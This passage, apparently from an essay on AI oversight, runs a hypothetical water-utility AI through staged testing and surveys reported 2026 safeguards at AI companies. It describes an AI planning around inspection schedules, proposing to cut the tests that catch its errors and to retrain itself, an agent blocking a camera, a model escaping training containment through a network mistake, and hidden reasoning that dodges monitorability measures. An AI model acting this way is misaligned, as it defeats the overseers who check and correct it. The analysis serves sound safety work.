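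While it looks for ideas, the AI may think about anything, including leaving out the chlorine. It might write that inspectors take samples only on weekday mornings. The engineers should then ask why that matters, and test its ideas at weekends too. If the AI's developers had trained it never to write such things, the engineers would have had no warning, and the AI might still have planned around the inspections.

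The AI proposes replacing half of the clumping chemical with a cheap plant extract. Even if nobody predicted this or can follow how the AI thought of it, the engineers can stir different doses into jars of river water and measure how clear each one becomes. But this check is incomplete, because water can leave a treatment plant clean and still corrode old pipes, picking up lead on its way to people's taps. This happened in Flint, Michigan, after the city changed its water source in 2014 without treating the water to prevent corrosion. The engineers should ask the AI what else its recipe would affect, and also test for problems it doesn't mention.

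An AI trained with MONA might never have suggested the extract if its overseers had thought the idea silly. Overseers would lose fewer good ideas if they approved any proposal that was safe and cheap to test, not just those they expected to work. The city could then use the test results to choose a recipe, while the developers kept those results out of the AI's reward so that it had less reason to look for recipes that score well on the test without working well.

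Next, the city lets the AI adjust the doses in a miniature plant that empties into the sewer. The engineers need to predict only the worst that could happen, perhaps some wasted chemicals and a broken pump, because the purpose of the experiment is to find out the results. They also have to check that the AI can't reach the main plant's computers. Running the water through lengths of old pipe for several months would show whether it dissolves lead.

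Silver and Sutton could fairly object that a miniature plant won't reproduce a flood or a whole city's pipes. At some point the AI or the engineers have to try the recipe on the real supply. The city could let the AI choose doses within the tested range, and have the plant return to the old recipe if the water becomes cloudy or the chlorine falls too low. Sensors can catch those problems quickly, but lead may do harm for a long time before anyone notices, so the engineers need good reason to expect no lead problem before they start. Starting in one district would limit the damage but put more of the risk on the people who live there. The city, not the AI, should decide whether the savings justify that risk.

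A year later, the AI reports that laboratory tests are now the plant's largest avoidable cost and suggests halving their number. It also asks to retrain itself on the plant's records. Both ideas may be sensible, but the tests are how the city would find out that the AI was wrong. An AI rewarded for saving money gains by removing them, just as the agent in the box game gained by blocking the camera. People who don't rely on the AI for their evidence should decide, and they should try any retrained version in the miniature plant first.

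In *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals*, Hudson (2025) suggests that this last restriction could have no drawback. He proposes ways to rewrite an agent's goal so that the agent is indifferent to being monitored or corrected, and says that making it indifferent to correction does not reduce its performance. An AI with such a goal could still point out that a test was wasteful, but would gain nothing by avoiding it. However, developers would also have to train an agent that actually had this goal.

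### What companies allow in late 2026

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models constantly try to break out of the training environment, and each model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before public release. These measures are close to the table's requirements for contained experiments.

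Containment has failed at least once since the attack on Hugging Face. On September 20, a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. A monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had wrongly predicted that the network would contain the model, but its monitoring limited the consequences.

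In November, the company introduced a halt system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job has an identification number, which the software running the model uses to check whether the job may continue. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the halt order arrives. In September it took up to 18 minutes for a person to start looking at the problem, so faster detection and decisions would help more than a faster switch. A halt also can't undo what a model has already done, which is a good reason to demand predictions before allowing actions that are hard to reverse.

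The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the models it covers use. Stricter security has also delayed work. In August, OpenAI said that many jobs involving Astra were still on hold until it could move them to safer environments. These burdens are substantial, but the monitoring doesn't restrict which ideas the models can consider.

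Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use similar arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls fully developed safety cases an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. The OpenAI study that predicts a decline in monitorability also describes it as a core pillar of these cases. As chains of thought reveal less, the company will have to rely more on containment and on watching what its models do, or allow them to do less.

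OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that misbehaved during limited use by employees, in ways earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Giving the model more freedom in small steps let OpenAI learn from mistakes while few people were using the model.

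Anthropic has introduced a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the wait gives researchers time to examine the model, and they can use it for safety work in the meantime if they judge it safe for internal use. CEO Dario Amodei wants a law requiring all leading developers to wait about 60 to 90 days.

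If a company finishes such a model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would make its newest model unavailable for capabilities research about 16% of the time. With a 90-day wait, the company would always have to do this research with the previous model, though it could still use the newest one for other work. The longer wait could slow progress considerably, since WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attribute much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

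Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work and what as capabilities work. The distinction is often unclear, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. A company could therefore obey the rule as written and still use its new model to improve the next one.

Outside evaluators could look for this if they had access to the company's work. Amodei wants them to have access much like an employee's, but Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not fully provided it because they want to protect their intellectual property. Without that access, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping to its 14 days.

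On November 30, OpenAI suggested that developers agree on how far AI may surpass people until better safeguards exist, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, using its perplexity and other tests. But looping a model's layers may allow more hidden reasoning than its perplexity suggests, so a limit based on perplexity alone would give developers a reason to add hidden reasoning in ways perplexity doesn't measure.
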